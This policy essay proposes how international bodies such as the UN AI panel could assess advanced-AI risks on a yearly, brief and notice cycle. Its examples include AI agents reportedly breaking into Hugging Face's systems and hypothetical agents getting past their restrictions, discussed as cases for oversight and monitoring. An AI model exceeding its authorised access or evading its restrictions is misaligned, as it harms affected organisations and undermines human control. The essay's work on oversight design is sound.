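The fast report would cover only the risks of advanced AI and would come out at least once a year. Independent academics would control the text, and governments might at most endorse the list of questions. The academics could then include forecasts and scenarios, which governments would probably dispute if they helped draft the report. This is close to what Bengio's team already did, but the report would have a permanent host, long-term funding and more countries taking part.

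Pouget and colleagues justified the split mainly by politics and technical depth. Another reason is that some evidence ages faster. Figures on the best models need yearly revision, while findings on the effects of laws could be revised less often.

Pouget and colleagues wanted only loose links between the fast yearly report and the UN report. The UN could sign a memorandum asking for the yearly report as an input to its own work, and the two bodies could exchange observers, hold joint events and share some advisers or staff. If the fast report had to wait for a UN decision, it would lose its speed. If the UN used it as the only source on advanced AI, countries that felt excluded might reject the UN report too. They also pointed out that a good report can influence the UN without any formal link. For example, the UN drew on the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change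 commissioned by the British government.

Robert Trager, a core contributor to the two-report plan, later helped write the proposal by Morse and colleagues, which put a council of states and a committee of experts inside one UN body. A single body would have been simpler to run, but a political dispute there could also delay the experts' yearly report.

### Three possible hosts

Pouget and colleagues used four criteria to judge possible hosts for the fast report. A competent host has money, expertise, experience and contacts. An independent one can draw on many governments and companies without falling under the influence of any. A robust one keeps working when its members or funders quarrel. An inclusive one attracts many kinds of countries, including at least those that develop and use the most advanced AI.

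| Host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The institutes had technical staff and close contact with companies, but they were new and mostly belonged to rich countries that were friendly with each other. The OECD has long published yearly technical reports such as its *Economic Outlook*, but it needs the consensus of its 38 member states, which do not include China. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific organisations, has members all over the world but often raises money project by project.

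Pouget and colleagues describe the council's committee on Antarctic research as an example of what the council can do. Countries pay for the committee and set its general direction, and scientists do the work. A similar arrangement for AI could adapt quickly to changes in the technology, but governments may feel little obligation to act on the results. In the Antarctic case, governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

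Pouget and colleagues did not choose a preferred option. If a "strong" rating is worth two points, "mixed" and "uncertain" one, and "weak" none, the council gets six points, the OECD five and the network four. If competence counts double, the council and the OECD tie at seven. The choice therefore depends on whether it is easier to give the council money and staff or to make the OECD more inclusive.

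Money and staff look easier to secure, especially after the past two years. The network's robustness no longer merits a "strong" rating, since the United States skipped two of the three joint tests. The United States also belongs to the OECD and declined to back the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, so it could probably have stopped an OECD edition. China belongs to neither body, and its relations with the United States are getting worse, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) indicates. The council is the only one of the three that governments do not run, and it could host the report while the British institute continued to lend technical staff.

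They preferred a host other than the UN for the fast report, because they doubted that the UN could match the British institute's technical knowledge and feared that running both reports would compromise the fast one's independence. But if only one report were possible, they thought a UN-led scientific report would probably be best. They also advised Britain to keep its process going until a successor was ready, and Britain still provides the secretariat.

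### What the UN built instead

The UN's member states created a panel whose work is much closer to the fast report. Its scientists publish every year, and no government approves their findings. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN could dilute the material on AI risks and lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

The warning about dilution was partly right. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the panel divided its first report among seven working groups, most of which dealt with subjects such as education, labour, democracy or culture. Advanced AI received less space than it would in a dedicated report. But the panel then devoted its whole first brief to the loss of human control, so its broad mandate did not stop it from addressing the most extreme risks.

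The warning about legitimacy is harder to judge. Governments approved the panel's members by a large majority, but they did not vote on its findings. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that the members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines. That is encouraging about the science, but it is weak evidence of what their governments would have accepted, because the members serve as individuals.

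The United Nations denies that the panel duplicates other work. It says the panel fills a gap that no existing body addresses, and it contrasts the panel with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". This answer does not mention the *International AI Safety Report*, although the UN has a seat on that report's advisory panel. In practice the two divide the work roughly like this:

| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel |
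|---|---|---|
| Abilities and risks of advanced AI | Main subject | Part of the yearly report, subject of the first brief |
| Jobs and human autonomy | Covered | Covered |
| Benefits, human rights, culture, environment | Mostly left out since 2026 | Covered |
| Developments between reports | Key Updates | Thematic briefs |
| Main occasion | AI summits | Global Dialogue |

Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, which is an extreme form of the expert-sharing that Pouget and colleagues recommended. Because he knows what both groups plan, he can keep them from duplicating each other's work. However, an attack on his judgement would damage both. Part of the reason for having two hosts was to stop trouble at one from spreading to the other. Appointing someone else to chair the next edition of the *International AI Safety Report* would restore some of that protection, and Bengio could stay on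 as an adviser.

The overlap on advanced AI is less wasteful than it looks, because a second report shortens the wait for coverage of new events. If an important event is equally likely at any time of year, and a yearly report has a two-month lag, readers wait eight months on average for a report that covers it. A second yearly report with the same lag, published in May when the first comes out in February, would cut the average to just under six months. Spacing the two reports evenly would cut it to five, so adding a second report provides most of the benefit even when the spacing is uneven. The benefit is largest on the subject that changes fastest. The two teams could still save work by sharing a list of the studies they have read and how reliable they found them.

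Nobody is producing the slow report that governments would help to write. The Global Dialogue lets governments react to the panel's findings, but only after the panel has chosen its topics. The Dialogue could end each year by sending the panel up to five questions, much as the members of the ozone treaty send questions to their experts. The panel would have to answer them or explain why it could not, and governments would still have no say over the wording of the answers. This would provide much of the relevance that Pouget and colleagues wanted from the slow report, without a multi-year cycle.

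### Which deadlines an international body can meet

An assessment can influence a decision only if it comes out before the decision is made, and the deadlines for decisions about AI range from three days to more than a year.

| Decision or duty | Time available | What an international body could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report to New York State | 72 hours | Nothing in time |
| Incident report to California | 15 days | A short notice, if the incident is public |
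| Whether to restrict a new model | Often before public release | General guidance written earlier |
| Proposed wait between model generations | 60 to 90 days | Guidance written earlier, possibly a brief |
| AI summit | About a year | A full report and updates |
| Global Dialogue in New York | Ten months after the first one | A full report |
| Review of the Global Digital Compact | From September 2027 | A full report with a newer brief |

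The reporting deadlines apply to companies, not to assessors. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state then has to decide how to respond, and a foreign scientist who learns of the incident from the news can't help with that decision. California's 15-day deadline is long enough to prepare a page of confirmed facts, but only if someone makes the incident public. Both states could help by telling the UN panel that a report exists, even if they withheld the details.

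Decisions about a single model depend on tests of that model. Before the US government asked for the preview of GPT-5.6 to be limited, it had asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of national security concerns about their cyber capabilities, as Hiscott and colleagues report. Governments without their own testers could not have judged either request, and neither could an international panel without access to the models. But a panel can publish advice in advance on which tests are still informative and what their results can prove.

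The same applies to the waiting period that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help to build the next one. METR's study of Anthropic took 77 days, so a similar study would fit into 90 days but not 60. If the UN panel then needed another 67 days for a brief, as it did in September, the brief would come out on day 144. The panel could finish in time only by working alongside the evaluators, and companies would have to let it see unfinished results. The panel would do better to publish a list of questions that every evaluator should answer during the wait.

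An international body does best to time its reports to international meetings, but so far the reports have come out very shortly before them. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the second edition was meant to inform discussions at the summit in India later that month. That left ministers' staff a few weeks at most to read 150 pages. In July, the UN panel left only five days between its report and the Global Dialogue. According to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the first full annual report is expected to inform the next Dialogue, in May 2027. Publishing it in early April would make the evidence a month older but give small delegations time to consult their ministries.

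The summit calendar could be more helpful. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommended choosing each host two years ahead, holding smaller technical and ministerial meetings between the yearly summits, and coordinating dates with the UN and the network of institutes. Report writers would then know their deadlines in advance, and the smaller meetings would give the shorter updates their own audience.

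But a fixed calendar works badly for unexpected events. If a yearly report is published two months after its evidence cut-off, only events in the last month before the cut-off reach readers within three months. That is one event in twelve if events are equally likely at any time. To cover the others that quickly, a body needs a trigger for starting an assessment when the event happens.

### A design with three tiers

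A body like the UN panel could combine a factual notice within days, a brief within weeks and a full report each year. The numbers below are illustrative, and the body could adjust them after a year or two.

| | Notice | Brief | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 5 days after the trigger | 8 weeks after the trigger | Fixed date each year |
| Trigger | AI agents break into another organisation's systems, a developer or government restricts a model as dangerous, or a measured ability reaches 1.5 times the expected level | A second source confirms the main facts of a notice, and they concern more than one company or country | The calendar |
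| Authors | Two members on duty, with staff | Eight members and two outside specialists | All 40 members and about 30 writers |
| Evidence standard | Statements by those directly involved, each attributed | Public evidence and named evaluators' judgements, with confidence levels | The same, with a cut-off two months before publication |
| Approval | Both duty members | 27 of 40 members for each main finding | 27 of 40 members, after comments from governments |
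| Review after release | Confirm, correct or withdraw within 14 days | Outside reviewers, new version within 90 days | Published replies to reviewers, monthly check of the main findings |
| Staff | 3 people all year | 5 people for 8 weeks | 8 people all year, writers one day a week for six months |

A notice would be a page long and would list what has happened, who has confirmed it and what nobody knows yet, without explaining causes. The UN panel already has a group that could do this work. At a meeting in Madrid in April, according to UN Transcripts, the panel's members formed an "agile" group to make urgent editorial decisions, with at least one volunteer from each of the seven working groups. If it had seven people and two were on duty each week, each would serve about once every three and a half weeks.

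The duty members must have no ties to the company concerned, a condition that is hard to meet in this field. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* reports that by 2022 more than 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry and fewer than 20% stayed in academia. The body would therefore need substitutes who could step in at short notice.

A brief would explain the event and what it implies. Oweke notes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that briefs from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI get less scientific scrutiny than its yearly reports. The design makes up for some of this by having outsiders review the method before any event and the text after release. Briefs can also follow the panel's first brief, which separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. Readers could then accept the account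 of the incident even if they doubted the scenarios.

The members' time limits the number of briefs. Most of them had two or three meetings a week on top of their normal jobs while writing the preliminary report. Four briefs a year, each written by eight different members, would occupy 32 of the 40. A fifth would occupy the other eight, leaving nobody free for a sixth. If more events qualified, the members would have to vote on which to cover and publish their reasons.

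The staff would cost less than the table may suggest. Three people would handle notices, and four briefs would take 160 person-weeks, or about three and a half full-time jobs. The yearly report would need eight staff, plus part-time writers equivalent to another three and a half. The total is about 18 full-time posts, which is more than the UN's current system of voluntary donations can safely support, because a duty team has to be in place before anything happens.

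The Hugging Face incident shows how much time the design could save. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, so a notice would have been due by 26 July, two days before employees of AI companies issued their appeal. The notice could have named the two companies and stated that the extent of the intrusion was still under investigation. The brief would have been due on 15 September, only six days before the actual brief came out, so almost all the time saved would have come from the notice.

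### A false alarm

METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.6 offers a realistic test of the capability trigger. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. If task length doubles every four months, the expected figure for the new model was:

5.33 hours × 2^(2.5/4) ≈ 8.2 hours

METR's first published figure of 14.5 hours was 1.8 times the expected level, so the trigger would have fired, and the duty members would have sent governments a notice about a jump that was partly a statistical mistake. The corrected figure of about 12 hours was just under 1.5 times that level, so the trigger would not have fired.

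The damage would have been limited. The notice would have had to include METR's wide confidence interval and a statement that the figure came from a single measurement by one organisation. Nobody would have started an eight-week brief without a second source, and METR published its correction on 3 March, before such a brief could have come out. The duty members would then have sent the correction, with the same prominence, to everyone who had received the notice.

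A stricter trigger, such as requiring the whole confidence interval to lie above the expected level, would have prevented the false alarm, but it would also have made any alarm impossible. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, less than half the central estimate. With an interval that wide, the central estimate would have had to be almost 19 hours to set off the trigger, but METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. It is better for the body to accept some mistaken notices and publish a yearly count of how many it had to correct. If more than, say, a quarter needed correcting, the threshold would probably be too low.

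Incident triggers will also produce false alarms, for example if a company blames an AI agent for something an employee did. The body can handle these in the same way, as long as the notice says who made the claim.

### A disputed finding

The dispute over the UN panel's first brief would test the middle tier. Tucker and colleagues objected to the incident the panel chose, how it framed that incident and the remedies it discussed.

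The design's published trigger would settle the objection about choice, but the question of framing is more difficult. Tucker and colleagues quote "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" as an example of wording that blames the model (Artifactory is a program for storing software components). The method for briefs could require writers to describe each failure together with the company decision that made it possible, or to say that the decision is unknown.

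The members would also vote separately on each part of a disputed finding. Suppose 39 agreed that the agents had broken their restrictions, 34 that OpenAI's oversight had been inadequate, and 25 that OpenAI's training methods were the main cause. The first two statements would pass. The third would miss the required 27 votes but stay in the brief as a disputed view, with the number of members who supported it. Under its present rule, the panel might leave out a point like this.

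Members might face pressure from their governments if everyone could see how they voted, so the brief should print only the totals, and members who disagree could choose whether to sign a dissent. A majority vote also doesn't make a scientific claim true. The brief should give the reasons on each side, since 25 votes based on one weak study deserve less weight than ten based on several good ones.

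The dispute over remedies would partly remain, because Tucker and colleagues' wish to start from corporate liability reflects a political preference as well as a reading of the evidence. The panel could compare the evidence on liability, insurance and technical safeguards in equal detail, but it could not recommend one without breaking its mandate. The critics' article appeared 15 days after the brief, early enough for the panel to respond in the new version due within 90 days.

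### A withheld dataset

Suppose three agents at one company get past their restrictions in a month, and the company refuses to say how many times it ran such agents. Nobody outside the company can then calculate how often the failure occurs. Three failures in 1,000 runs (0.3%) would justify stopping the agents at once, but three in a million might not.

The brief's writers would ask the company for the number in the first week and give it two weeks to answer. Two weeks is reasonable, since Anthropic needed only one to refuse the British committee's request for METR's full assessment. If the company refused, the brief would state that at least three failures had occurred and that the rate was unknown, and it would list the request and the company's reason for refusing.

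The company could protect its secrets by releasing only a lower limit on the number of runs. If it disclosed that it had run the agents more than 100,000 times, readers would know that the rate of detected failures was below 0.003%. But the company would benefit from a large number, so the writers should not rely on its word alone. An evaluator working inside the company could check the limit without publishing the exact figure. The evaluator could also say whether the company's monitoring would have caught most failures, since the detected rate could be low just because the company rarely looks for failures.

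If the company sent the data in the seventh week, the writers would leave the data for the next version. The yearly report would give the company another chance to supply the number, and if the company still refused, the report could list the refusal next to its competitors' answers.
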